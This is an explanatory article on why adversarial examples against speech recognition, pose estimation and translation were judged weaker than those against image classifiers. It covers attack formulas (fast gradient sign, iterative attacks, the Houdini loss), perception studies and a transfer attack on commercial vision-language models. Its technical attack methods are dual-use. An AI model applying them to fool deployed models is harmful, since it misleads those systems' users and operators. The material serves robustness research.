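# Why adversarial examples for speech recognition, pose estimation and machine translation are weaker than those for image recognition

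## Adversarial examples and how the three tasks work

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong but a person notices nothing unusual. The standard case involves an image classifier, a model that assigns each picture one label from a fixed list. Suppose the classifier labels a photo "panda". An attacker adds a faint pattern of noise, called the perturbation, and the classifier labels the result "gibbon", although the two photos look the same to a person.

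Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. For a given image, they searched for the smallest perturbation that would make a network output a chosen wrong label, and for every network and image they tried, they found one that was hard to see. AlexNet labelled a whole set of altered photographs "ostrich" after labelling the originals correctly. On handwritten digits, a classifier was still right about half the time under random noise that made the digits hardly readable, but it was never right under adversarial perturbations roughly a sixteenth as strong. The harm therefore depends much more on the direction of the change than on its size. The definition has barely changed since, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still refers to a natural-looking input, a very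 small distance from the original, and a wrong output.

### The attack as an optimisation problem

To train a classifier, an engineer picks a loss function, a number that is high when the model's output is far from the correct answer, and adjusts the model's parameters until the loss is low on the training data. An attacker leaves the parameters alone and adjusts the input, so as to make the loss high. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the attacker's problem in a form that covers most of the methods before and since:

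maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here x is the original image, y its correct label, θ the model's fixed parameters, L the loss and δ the perturbation. The condition on the right is the norm bound. The norm ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change to any single pixel value, so with ε = 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255, the attacker may lighten or darken every pixel by up to eight levels. Szegedy and colleagues had instead measured size by the Euclidean length ‖δ‖₂, which allows a large change to a few pixels if the rest barely change.

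Researchers use a norm bound in place of a human viewer's judgement because a computer can check it. This works reasonably well for images. In the main experiments of *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) kept ε at 16 or below, on the grounds that people perceive such perturbations as slight noise, if at all.

Trying out perturbations at random would get nowhere, since a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values to set. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input removes the difficulty. It is a list with one entry for each pixel value, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that value went up a little. Backpropagation, the algorithm that training already relies on, computes the whole list in one backward pass through the network. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing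 Adversarial Examples*, built the simplest possible attack on it, the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

The attack changes every pixel value by exactly ε, increasing it where its gradient entry is positive and decreasing it where the entry is negative. It is a single-step attack because it computes the gradient once and then moves the image straight to the edge of what the norm bound allows. "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" used it to make a classifier label a panda as a gibbon by changing each pixel by about one brightness level.

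### Why tiny changes add up

A toy linear classifier shows the arithmetic. Its input is a grey image of 20 by 20 pixels, which gives 400 values between 0 and 1. It multiplies each pixel by a weight, adds up the products, and outputs "cat" if the total is above zero and "dog" if it is below. Suppose every weight is either +0.25 or −0.25, and one cat picture scores +1, which the usual logistic formula converts to a 73% probability of "cat".

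Now suppose an attacker changes each pixel by 0.02, about five of the 255 grey levels, lowering it where the weight is positive and raising it where the weight is negative. Each change lowers the score by only 0.25 × 0.02 = 0.005, but all 400 together lower it by 400 × 0.005 = 2. The score falls from +1 to −1, and the probability of "cat" falls from 73% to 27%. If the attacker had chosen the direction of each change at random, most of the changes would have cancelled out, and the typical shift in the score would have been √400 × 0.005 = 0.1.

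In general, with n inputs and weights of average size m, the score shifts by ε·m·n, so the shift grows with the number of inputs even when the bound ε stays the same. In a picture of 40,000 pixels with weights of the same size, a hundredth of the change per pixel, far less than one grey level, would produce the same shift of 2.

Goodfellow and colleagues tested the fast gradient sign method on a linear model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. With ε = 0.25, the model's error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. A change of a quarter of the full brightness range is plainly visible, but people can still read the digits easily. The method finds the worst perturbation within the bound exactly for a linear model, but only approximately for a deep network. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that it still works on deep networks because the parts of modern networks behave largely linearly.

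That last claim has not held up well as a full explanation. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) traces how a network's output changes along a straight line between two inputs. In its experiments, an image and its adversarial counterpart lie on different linear pieces of the network, with more bends along the adversarial direction than along a random one. The toy classifier therefore explains how small changes accumulate, but it is not a complete theory of deep networks. The bends also make a gradient computed at the original image less accurate as the image changes.

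Iterative attacks deal with this by taking many small steps and recomputing the gradient at each. Kurakin and colleagues proposed the basic version:

xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y))), starting from x₀ = x

The clip operation keeps every pixel within ε of its original value. They set the step size α to one brightness level and the number of steps to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, which is ten steps for ε = 8. They then compared the methods on 50,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. The single-step attack halved the share of correct first guesses even at the smallest ε, but raising ε to as much as 32 had almost no further effect. The iterative attack fooled the classifier more often, with finer perturbations that left the picture intact.

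Mądry and colleagues checked whether an iterative search might still get stuck at a poor solution. For a handful of test images, they ran the attack from 100,000 random starting points within the norm bound. The searches ended at different perturbations with nearly the same loss. Calling image attacks "reliable" largely means that an attacker with the gradient can start almost anywhere and do about the same damage.

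### Kinds of attack

An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong output, while a targeted attack has to produce a particular wrong output chosen in advance. To make the attacks in the formulas above targeted, the attacker replaces the correct label y with the target label and subtracts the gradient term instead of adding it, which lowers the loss for the target. ImageNet contains several breeds of sled dog, and an untargeted attack can succeed just by making the classifier mistake one for another. Kurakin and colleagues therefore targeted the label that the classifier rated least likely, such as an aeroplane for a dog. The distinction matters even more when the output is a sentence. Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out in *Audio Adversarial Examples* that an attacker gains little by making a speech recogniser misspell one word.

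In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model, including its parameters, and can therefore compute gradients. Akhtar and Mian (2018), in *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision*, use "black-box" for attacks made without knowledge of the target model's parameters, while Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, use it for attacks in which the attacker can observe only the model's outputs. Under either definition, the attacker can't compute the gradients directly, and there are two common ways around this. The first is to query the model repeatedly. Akhtar and Mian describe an attack that starts with 400 candidate changes to a single pixel, mutates them at random and keeps those that most affect the classifier's output probabilities. It fooled three networks on about 71% of the test images. The second is transfer,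 in which the attacker makes the adversarial example on a model they own and hopes it also works on the target. Szegedy and colleagues found that it often did, even between networks trained on separate halves of the data.

### From waveform to sentence

All of this was developed for a system that outputs one label, whereas a speech recogniser produces a sentence in several stages. The recording is a waveform, a list of numbers that track air pressure. DeepSpeech, the recogniser that Carlini and Wagner attacked, takes 16,000 of these numbers per second. A preprocessing step cuts the waveform into 50 short frames per second and measures the energy at each frequency in each frame. For every frame, a neural network then outputs a probability for each letter, the space and a "blank" symbol. Other recognisers use word pieces, which are common fragments of words, instead of letters. Finally, because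 a single letter usually stretches over several frames, a decoder searches for the sentence that best fits the whole sequence of probabilities. Three seconds of speech is therefore 48,000 numbers, which the recogniser turns into 150 sets of letter probabilities and then into perhaps eight words.

The word error rate (WER), the usual measure of quality, is the number of word substitutions, deletions and insertions needed to turn the correct transcript into the system's output, divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. If the speaker said "please call the bank tomorrow" and the output is "please fall the bank", there is one substitution and one deletion in five words, so WER = 2/5 = 40%. Because insertions count, the rate can exceed 100%. *Houdini* (Cisse, Neverova and colleagues, 2017) attacked a recogniser that had a WER of 12% on unaltered audiobook recordings.

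### From image to joints

Human pose estimation starts from an image, like classification, but outputs the position of each joint, such as the left elbow or right knee. MPII, a widely used benchmark, marks 16 joints per person. Shah, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *On the Robustness of Human Pose Estimation*, sort the systems into two families. Direct-regression models such as DeepPose compute each joint's coordinates directly from the image. Heatmap models, which became the standard, instead produce a grid of scores for each joint. *KPTransfer* (2019) describes each cell's score as the probability that the joint lies there. The position of the highest-scoring cell gives the joint's coordinates.

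The best-known heatmap model, from *Stacked Hourglass Networks for Human Pose Estimation* (2016), is a sequence of "hourglasses", named for their shape. Each hourglass shrinks its internal picture of the scene to a coarse grid, which captures the overall layout of the body, and then expands it to recover exact positions. Each one after the first refines the heatmaps of the one before. Training minimizes the squared difference between the model's heatmaps and ideal ones, which have a smooth bump at the true position of each joint.

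Researchers score the result by PCKh, the share of joints that the system places within a set fraction of the person's head size, normally half, from their true position. If the head measures 60 pixels, the tolerance is 30 pixels, and a system that places 12 of 16 joints within it has PCKh = 12/16 = 75%. Joints get no partial credit, so an elbow that is 29 pixels off counts as fully correct and moving it 2 pixels further away makes it fully wrong.

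### From one language to another

A neural machine translator splits the source sentence into word pieces and looks up each piece's embedding, a vector of several hundred numbers, in a table. The encoder then combines these vectors so that each one also reflects its neighbours. The vector for "bank", for example, differs beside "river" and beside "loan". The decoder generates the translation one piece at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every piece in the target vocabulary, based on the source sentence and the pieces generated so far, so an early mistake can alter everything after it. The system adds a likely piece and repeats the process until it reaches an end marker.

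The embeddings are continuous, like pixel values, but an attacker can't enter them directly and has to supply words or characters. Even a small edit to a word can change the meaning of the text, as Vakanski (2023) notes in *Adversarial Examples in Text and Audio Data*.

Scoring a translation is also less clear-cut, since most sentences have many good translations. BLEU compares the output with one or more human reference translations. For each length from one to four words, it calculates the share of the output's word sequences that also occur in the reference. It then takes the geometric mean of the four shares and multiplies it by a penalty if the output is too short. With the reference "the cat sat on the red mat" and the output "the cat sat on the mat", the shares are 6/6, 4/5, 3/4 and 2/3. Their geometric mean is 0.795 and the penalty for having six words instead of seven is 0.846, so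 BLEU = 0.795 × 0.846 = 0.67.

BLEU gives no credit for a word that is nearly right. The alternative, chrF, compares sequences of characters, usually up to six long. It combines precision (the share of the output's sequences that occur in the reference) with recall (the share of the reference's sequences that occur in the output) and by convention gives recall more weight. For the output "walks" against the reference "walked", counting only single letters and pairs, average precision P is 0.775 and average recall R is 0.633, so chrF = 5PR/(4P + R) = 0.66. Comparing whole words would give a match of zero. An attacker tries to lower BLEU, chrF and PCKh but raise WER.

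### The contrast as it looked from 2017 to 2019

By 2017 researchers had good reason to regard image attacks as invisible and reliable, and the first attacks on the other tasks were less successful. Cisse and colleagues, who attacked speech recognition and pose estimation with the same method, judged targeted attacks on speech "much more challenging" than those on vision systems. *Weighted-Sampling Audio Adversarial Example Attack* (2019) reports that earlier attacks on speech transcription added noticeable noise and took several hours of computing per example, and that most of Carlini and Wagner's examples stopped working when someone added a trace of random noise. Shah and colleagues found pose estimators relatively robust and single-step attacks on them "surprisingly ineffective". *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), a review of the field, treats the gradient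 attacks that work on images as not applicable to text.

The evidence was less uniform than this suggests. In January 2018, Carlini and Wagner had already made DeepSpeech output an exact target sentence for every recording they tried, with perturbations that were on average 31 decibels quieter than the speech. The 2019 review calls those perturbations inaudible, but *Weighted-Sampling Audio Adversarial Example Attack*, from the same year, describes the noise from the same method as non-negligible. Because the two papers disagree about whether the same attack is audible, the claim that attacks outside image recognition are weaker is not yet settled. It describes three years of results on particular systems with the methods available at the time, and each proposed cause needs testing against later work.

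## What makes an adversarial example good

Two papers from 2019 disagree about whether the noise from the same attack is audible, partly because "strong" and "weak" each cover several qualities. An adversarial example can have one of these qualities without the others. Five matter for comparing images with speech, poses and translations: concealment, naturalness, preserved content, precision, and effort and reach.

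### Five qualities

An adversarial example is concealed if a person does not notice the change, even with the original at hand. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) calls such a perturbation indistinguishable. The paper treats this as a matter of degree, since an attacker may benefit from being harder to catch even if detection is still possible.

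Naturalness is a weaker requirement than imperceptibility. The altered input only has to seem ordinary to a person who hasn't seen the original, so the changes can be large. For example, a photograph with a recoloured back wall can look natural, even though anyone comparing it with the original would notice the new colour immediately.

Content is preserved if the correct answer for the altered input is the same as for the original. For image classifiers, *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) requires that the label people most often give the altered image be the one they most often give the original. A change can preserve content even if everybody notices it. Gilmer and colleagues describe a pirate who streams a boxing match and has to get past software that recognises the broadcast. The pirate can crop the picture or refilm a television screen, and the audience will put up with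 it.

A targeted attack needs precision, meaning that the model gives the wrong output the attacker intended. Precision is harder to achieve when there are more possible outputs. An attacker who causes random errors in a classifier with 1,000 labels hits the chosen wrong label once in 999 tries on average. A speech recogniser that can put any of 10,000 words in each of eight places has 10³² possible outputs. Some attacks have a goal between causing any error and producing one exact output, such as forcing a particular word into a translation.

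How good an adversarial example is depends partly on how much computing time or how many queries the attack needs, and on whether the example still works on other models, after compression, or through a loudspeaker. Computing time varies widely even for one task. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), one image attack took 546 seconds per picture on a single graphics card, while two others took 22 and 24 seconds.

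Improving one quality often worsens another. In *How stealthy is stealthy?*, Panebianco, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) altered photographs of cats until a classifier labelled them as dogs, then saved them as JPEGs, the usual compressed format on the web. They also asked 127 people how altered the pictures looked. Pictures made with an attack called SimBA-DCT looked relatively unaltered to viewers, but only 1.3% still fooled the classifier after compression. For the Square Attack, which lays large squares over the picture, the figure was 15.3%, but the changes were easy to see. Speech attacks involve a similar trade-off. In *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019) report that a louder perturbation holds up better against room echo but is easier to hear.

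### Four hard cases

Hardly anyone would notice if a photograph were shifted one pixel to the right, but at a sharp edge a black pixel may replace a white one. The largest change is then the full 255 levels, far beyond any norm bound in use. *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, 2018) gives figures for two small colour photographs after a slight shift or rotation. At least 3,010 of the 3,072 values changed, and the largest change was at least 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1.

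*Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (2018) reports that shifting an image by one fixed pixel changed the network's answer about 30% of the time, and *Lost in Translation* (2024) still finds inconsistent answers in newer models such as DINOv2. The shift takes no effort and meets the criteria for concealment, naturalness and content, but it has no precision because the attacker can't choose which wrong answer the network gives.

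A faint hiss on a voice recording is the opposite case. If it changes no audio sample by more than 0.3% of the full range, its norm is tiny, but a listener can still hear it. The voice may cover the hiss while the speaker talks, but not during a pause. The hiss then fails at concealment, though it may still sound natural, since someone who has only this recording may blame a cheap microphone. Early speech attacks were prone to audible hiss because, as Qin and colleagues note, their norm bound spreads a small perturbation evenly through the whole recording.

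*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) points out that a change to text can never be completely hidden, because two different strings of characters are never entirely indistinguishable. A typo such as "tommorow" is visible, but it preserves the content as long as readers can correct the word. A sentence that looks natural in a small child's homework may still raise suspicion in an academic paper.

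Adding one word to "The bridge is safe" gives "The bridge is not safe". The new sentence is short and fluent and doesn't look suspicious, but it means the opposite, so its correct translation must too. If the translation system translates it correctly, the attack has failed.

Morris and colleagues use Shakespeare's "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" to show that the number of edits is a poor measure of how good an adversarial example is. Changing "summer's" to "winter's" replaces only a few letters but alters the meaning. Writing "5umm3r's" and misspelling "compare" takes more edits, but a patient reader can still recover the line. "Am I gonna compare thee" keeps the meaning and the grammar but looks wrong because Shakespeare never used "gonna". Even an edit that keeps the meaning can change the correct answer. For example, replacing "why" with "wherefore" does so for a program that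 distinguishes modern English from early modern English.

### From a small norm to an invisible change

Qin and colleagues state outright the assumption behind norm bounds on images: minimising the norm gives a visually indistinguishable picture, whereas for audio it does not give an indistinguishable sound. Spelled out, the argument for images is this:

- The attacker changes no pixel value by more than ε.
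- A person cannot see a change of ε in a pixel value.
- A perturbation made up entirely of changes too small to see is itself too small to see.
- Therefore a person cannot see the perturbation.

The attack enforces the limit on each pixel, so that premise is safe. Whether a person can see a change of ε depends on what surrounds the pixel. *GreedyFool* (2020) gives a formula for the smallest visible change, where I is the highest brightness in a small window around the pixel:

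17(1 − √(I/127)) + 3 if I ≤ 127

3(I − 127)/128 + 3 if I > 127

The threshold is 20 levels on black, 3 on mid-grey and 6 on white. By this formula, a change of 8 levels stays hidden only where I is below about 63, while a change of 2 levels stays hidden everywhere. Texture also hides noise, so a perturbation that disappears in grass may show in a clear sky.

Judging the whole picture from single pixels is even less reliable, because the visibility of the changes depends on how they are arranged. Sharif and colleagues asked 399 people to label small images. Some images were unaltered, some were altered to fool only a classifier, and some were altered by about the same amount to mislead people too.

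| Limit on the change | Unaltered | Attack on the classifier | Attack on people too |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 4–5% of pixels, handwritten digits | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| Euclidean distance of 6, colour photographs | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| Largest change of 0.1, colour photographs | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The percentages are the shares of labels that people got right. At these bounds, a small norm doesn't guarantee that people will miss the change or that the image will keep its content. The bounds are loose, however, since 0.1 is about 25 of 255 levels. Sharif and colleagues accept that a lower limit might make it impossible to fool people. They say that something besides the bound must be hiding the changes in published adversarial examples, not that those examples look wrong. People may also miss a change and still be affected by it. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and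 machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) finds that subtle perturbations sway people's perception too.

Arrangement matters for ordinary attacks as well. In one of the viewer studies in *Pushing the Frontier*, ten people each saw 40 pictures, ten from each of four attacks with a bound of 16 levels, and picked the 20 that looked most perturbed. They picked 84% of the pictures from an attack called AnyAttack, 54% from SSA-CWA, and 30% and 32% from the other two. Because all 40 pictures were perturbed and each viewer had to pick half, these figures rank the attacks but don't measure how often people would notice them. The average change was slightly larger for SSA-CWA than for AnyAttack, so the ranking doesn't follow the average size of the change. *IAP* (2025) found an even wider spread for adversarial patches, which are perturbations confined to one area of a picture.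 Its 28 viewers picked out one kind 4.2% of the time and another 94.5% of the time.

Using ε to compare attacks also requires that a larger norm mean a more visible change. The one-pixel shift is a counterexample, because it can have a large norm and still be hard to see. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) gives another, in which a handwritten digit can be closer under three common norms to a digit of a different class than to a noisy copy of itself.

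Other automatic measures have not solved the problem. Fazlija and colleagues tested six attacks that ignore norm bounds and recolour a photograph or rebuild it with an image generator. They had 346 people rate pictures from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"), and required the average ratings for altered and real pictures to be within 0.2 of each other. The closest attack, AdvPP, had a gap of 1.1 and fooled the classifier only 8% of the time. Natural Color Fool succeeded 92% of the time but had the widest gap, 2.7, yet a combined score from eight automatic quality measures ranked its pictures best. The classifier had been hardened against norm-bounded attacks, so the attacks may have needed larger changes than they would against an ordinary classifier.

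### Where changes to images become visible

In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, Redgrave and Czajka (2025) showed 330 people photographs of birds, one at a time, and asked whether each was perturbed. People mostly missed perturbations bounded at 1 or 2 levels, but caught more than half of those bounded at 4 levels and over 80% at 8. Two undefended classifiers labelled 74% and 77% of unaltered bird photographs correctly, but less than 0.2% of those perturbed with a bound of 1 level.

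Image attacks therefore deserve a narrower version of their reputation. An attacker who has full access to an undefended classifier, and who will accept any wrong label, can succeed with changes that people rarely notice. *Enhancing Adversarial Defense via Brain Activity Integration Without Adversarial Examples* (2025) supports this. It cites a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 40 decibels as the threshold above which people see no change, and its attacks that change pixel values by 2 levels exceed that threshold. If every pixel value changes by 2 levels, the ratio is 20·log₁₀(255/2) = 42 decibels; at 8 levels it is only 30.

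Smaller pictures give the attacker fewer pixels to change. On photographs of 32 by 32 pixels, one of Redgrave and Czajka's undefended classifiers was still right 39% of the time at 1 level and 6% at 2. This is consistent with tiny changes adding up over many inputs, though the networks and labels also differed. Defences force the attacker to make even larger changes. The accuracy of one bird classifier trained to resist attacks fell only from 61% to 51% at 1 level. Reducing it to 8% took 8 levels, a change that most viewers notice.

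Attackers also need larger changes when they lack access to the model and want a particular output. M-Attack-V2, the main attack in *Pushing the Frontier*, builds its perturbation using freely available models and relies on it also working on commercial ones. It tries to make a commercial model describe a picture as if it showed a different image chosen in advance. The table compares its results with those for the bird photographs.

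| Largest change (of 255 levels) | Bird photographs: altered ones that viewers caught | M-Attack-V2: altered pictures that viewers caught | M-Attack-V2: success on Grok 4.7 | M-Attack-V2: success on Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | few | – | – | – |
| 4 | more than half | – | 57% | 20% |
| 8 | over 80% | 27% | 98% | 69% |
| 16 | – | 42% | 100% | 94% |

At 8 levels, the two studies' detection rates differ widely, at over 80% and 27%. The studies used different attacks and pictures, and Redgrave and Czajka's viewers saw each bird in five versions, which made comparison easier. Viewers of the M-Attack-V2 pictures also wrongly flagged about 7% of the clean ones at 8 levels and 2% at 16, so some of the detections at 8 levels may have been guesses. In Shah and colleagues' study of pose images, viewers' average ratings stayed below "perceptible" up to 8 levels and rose well above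 it at 16.

Most people do not see changes of 1 or 2 levels. Whether they notice changes of 4 to 8 levels depends on the attack, the picture and the viewer, and at 16 levels a substantial share of people notice even a well-hidden attack. Many image attacks use changes of 8 or 16 levels, so calling them invisible holds other attacks to a standard that these image attacks do not meet.

### Comparing the tasks fairly

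A fair comparison would match attacks by how often people detect them, since 8 brightness levels, a given loudness and three changed letters have no common unit. For each task, researchers would find the largest perturbation whose detection rate exceeds the false-alarm rate by no more than an agreed amount. They would then compare how often attacks succeed within that limit. Fazlija and colleagues recommend an equivalence test, which counts altered and unaltered inputs as alike only if the data rule out a difference larger than a margin fixed beforehand. Simply failing to find a difference would not be enough, because a small study can easily miss one.

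For a fair comparison, people would also have to answer the same question in every task. The bird study showed single pictures, which strictly speaking tests whether they look natural to forewarned viewers, whereas Qin and colleagues require that listeners cannot tell the altered recording from the original. A reader with both versions of a sentence will always find the edit, so text attacks would always fail the second test, but they can do well on naturalness and preserved content.

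To be comparable, attacks also need the same goal, access to the model and amount of computation. The bird classifiers failed almost completely at 1 level when any wrong species counted as a success for the attacker, while Qin and colleagues counted only an exact match to the sentence the attacker chose.

Loose constraints on what counts as a valid adversarial example can reverse the ranking of attacks even within a single task. TextFooler, an attack on text classifiers, had a higher published success rate than GeneticAttack, but it also allowed replacement words that were less similar in meaning to the originals. When Morris and colleagues applied the same constraints to both, GeneticAttack's search method was more successful.

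How much concealment matters depends on the attacker's goal. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service where an attacker would need an input indistinguishable from the original, and found no compelling example. An attacker who plays a hidden command to a voice assistant while its owner is in the room only needs a sound that arouses no suspicion, because the owner has no original to compare it with.

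## Error measures that cannot be differentiated

A gradient attack needs a measure that changes slightly whenever the input changes slightly. WER and PCKh, which researchers use to judge speech recognisers and pose estimators, stay constant under most small changes and then jump. Suppose a speaker says "please call the bank tomorrow" and the recogniser gives "call" a probability of 0.9 and "fall" 0.1. If an attacker perturbs the recording until the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, the transcript stays the same and the WER is still zero. Once "fall" becomes more probable than "call", the WER jumps to 20%. PCKh changes only when a predicted joint moves into or out of the allowed distance from its true position. The gradient of either measure is zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jumps, so the attacker cannot use it to work out how to change the input.

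Attackers therefore optimise a surrogate loss, a differentiable substitute for the task error, the measure by which people judge the system. They usually use the model's training loss. For many speech recognisers this is the CTC (connectionist temporal classification) loss, the negative logarithm of the summed probabilities of all the ways to spread the letters of the correct transcript over the audio frames. For heatmap pose estimators it is often the squared error of the heatmaps. Cisse and colleagues argue that this substitution makes such systems harder to attack, because a rise in the training loss need not raise WER or lower PCKh.

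### Why the substitution works for classifiers

A classifier's error is also a count, 0 for a right label and 1 for a wrong one. Attackers replace it with a surrogate loss, the cross-entropy −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives the correct label. For training, statisticians have established a firm link between the two, which *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (2025) calls calibration. As the scores for an input bring the expected surrogate loss towards its minimum, they end up favouring the label most likely to be correct. *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) gives an exact test for two labels and a convex loss (one whose graph never curves downwards) that is a function of the model's margin in favour of the correct label. Minimising such a loss also minimises the error rate if and only if the function has a negative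 derivative at zero.

The theorem concerns lowering the average loss, whereas an attacker raises the loss on one input. Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, explain why this difference matters. With logarithms to base 2, the cross-entropy is an upper bound on the classifier's error, because a wrong answer means that p, the probability given to the correct label, is at most one half, so −log₂ p is at least 1. Lowering the cross-entropy therefore limits the error, but an attacker can raise it without causing a wrong answer.

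In a numerical version of their example, a classifier has 1,000 labels. One perturbation gives the correct label a probability of 0.0011 and every other label 0.001 or less. Another gives the correct label 0.49 and one wrong label 0.51. The cross-entropy, in natural logarithms, is 6.8 for the first and 0.7 for the second. An attacker who maximises cross-entropy will choose the first perturbation, although only the second produces a wrong answer.

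An attack on a classifier can raise the cross-entropy without causing an error, but only up to a limit. If the correct label still ranks first among K labels, its probability is at least 1/K, so the cross-entropy is at most ln K, or 6.9 for 1,000 labels. Any perturbation that pushes it higher has caused an error. This flaw hardly matters for undefended classifiers, which are easy to fool, but Robey and colleagues note that attacks that maximise the cross-entropy tend to make defended classifiers look more robust than they are. Their own attack searches separately for each wrong label, maximising that label's score minus the correct label's score. A positive difference is by definition an error. On small photographs with ten labels, this attack matched AutoAttack, a much more elaborate combination of attacks.

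### What changes with sentences and poses

An attacker can run a separate search for each wrong output when there are ten labels, but not when there are 10³² possible sentences. The highest loss at which a prediction can still be correct is 6.9 with 1,000 labels and 74 with 10³² sentences. Exceeding that limit guarantees only that the predicted sentence has at least one wrong word.

A loss summed over many parts can also rise while every part stays correct. In the earlier five-word sentence, if the words are treated as independent, a perturbation that lowers the probability of every correct word to 0.6 gives a loss of 5 × 0.51 = 2.6 and a WER of zero. A perturbation that lowers only "call" to 0.4, so that "fall" becomes the most likely word, and leaves the other four words at 0.99 gives a smaller loss, 0.96, but a WER of 20%.

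Heatmaps have the same weakness. Suppose a model outputs a perfect heatmap of 64 by 64 cells, blank except for a bump of height 1 with a standard deviation of one cell. Raising every cell by 0.1 adds 4,096 × 0.01 ≈ 41 to the squared error without moving the predicted joint. Moving the bump far enough that it doesn't overlap its old position changes the predicted joint position but adds only about 6.

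According to Cisse and colleagues, nobody had proved a guarantee like the one for classifiers for the losses commonly used on these tasks, including CTC. At best, they write, one can expect a high correlation with the task error. In the same year, Osokin, Bach and Lacoste-Julien (2017) showed in *On Structured Prediction Theory with Calibrated Convex Surrogate Losses* that such guarantees are possible, by constructing a convex surrogate for any task error over a finite set of outputs. For some task errors, however, an engineer has to bring the surrogate exponentially close to its minimum before the guarantee is useful. They also found that a surrogate without the full guarantee can reach a moderate accuracy exponentially faster.

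These results also concern training. Cisse and colleagues infer that an attacker who increases a consistent surrogate loss can expect to increase the task error. But consistency describes the surrogate's behaviour near its minimum, and an attacker moves away from that minimum. Classifiers have no general guarantee in that direction either. How far the surrogate and the task error diverge under attack therefore has to be measured experimentally.

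### The Houdini loss

Cisse and colleagues proposed a surrogate that contains the task error itself:

ℓ_H(x, y) = P[g(x, y) − g(x, ŷ) < γ] · ℓ(ŷ, y), with γ drawn from N(0, 1)

Here y is the correct output, ŷ is the model's prediction, and g(x, ·) is the score that the model gives to a complete output. For a speech recogniser, the algorithm behind the CTC loss computes this score. The task error is ℓ(ŷ, y), for example the WER of the predicted transcript. The first factor is the probability that the score of the correct output minus the score of the prediction is less than γ, a random draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

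The Houdini loss is the task error multiplied by a probability, so it never exceeds the task error. An attacker needs a lower bound like this, because a loss of 0.3 then guarantees a WER of at least 30%. The bound is also fairly tight. The model predicts the output with the highest score, so the correct output's score minus the predicted output's score is zero or negative, and a standard normal draw exceeds that difference at least half the time. The loss is therefore at least half the task error, and it approaches the full task error as the wrong output's score rises further above the correct output's.

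Its gradient has a simple form. With δ for the score gap, the derivatives with respect to the two scores are

∂ℓ_H/∂g(x, y) = −(1/√(2π)) · e^(−δ²/2) · ℓ(ŷ, y)

∂ℓ_H/∂g(x, ŷ) = +(1/√(2π)) · e^(−δ²/2) · ℓ(ŷ, y)

and the derivative with respect to the score of any other output is zero. Backpropagation carries these values back to the input. An attacker who follows the gradient lowers the score of the correct output and raises that of the wrong one. As Wiyatno and colleagues point out, this gives a direction even when a small step leaves the task error unchanged.

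To see the size of the gradient, suppose the recogniser outputs "please fall the bank", which has a task error of 0.4. The last column gives the corresponding derivative of the cross-entropy when the choice is between just these two transcripts.

| Score gap δ | Probability | Houdini loss | Size of Houdini's derivative | Size of cross-entropy's derivative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.69 | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.62 |
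| −3 | 0.999 | 0.399 | 0.0018 | 0.95 |

The attack's gradient is about 80 times smaller at a margin of −3, where the wrong transcript is well ahead, than at −0.5, where it is barely ahead. The gradient of the cross-entropy instead grows as the wrong transcript gets further ahead.

Because the formula contains δ², the gradient is just as weak at a gap of +3, where the model is correct by a wide margin. Cisse and colleagues expected the gaps in trained networks to be too small for this to matter. The definition also causes a problem at the start of an untargeted attack, because a correct prediction has zero task error and therefore zero Houdini loss. Cisse and colleagues therefore replaced ŷ with another output, such as the one with the second-highest score.

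An older surrogate, the structured probit loss, is also closely tied to the task error. It averages that error over many copies of the model, each with random noise added to its parameters. A stable gradient takes hundreds to thousands of model runs per step. Cisse and colleagues tried it on speech with 20 copies. It produced more wrong characters than Houdini did, but listeners could tell every altered recording from the original.

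### Untargeted attacks with Houdini

Cisse and colleagues attacked a stacked hourglass network for pose estimation, using 3,000 validation images from MPII. Their rival output for each joint was the highest-scoring position that PCKh counts as wrong. Their attack reduced PCKh from 89.4 to 0.57 in 100 iterations. An attack using the squared-error training loss reduced it only to 24.12 in 100 iterations, and had not caused a comparable drop even after 300.

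In one image, 55 iterations were enough to reduce PCKh from 81.25 to zero, but Cisse and colleagues observe that the resulting poses still looked plausible. The network confused left and right limbs, placed joints imprecisely or combined joints from several people, all mistakes that pose estimators also make without an attacker.

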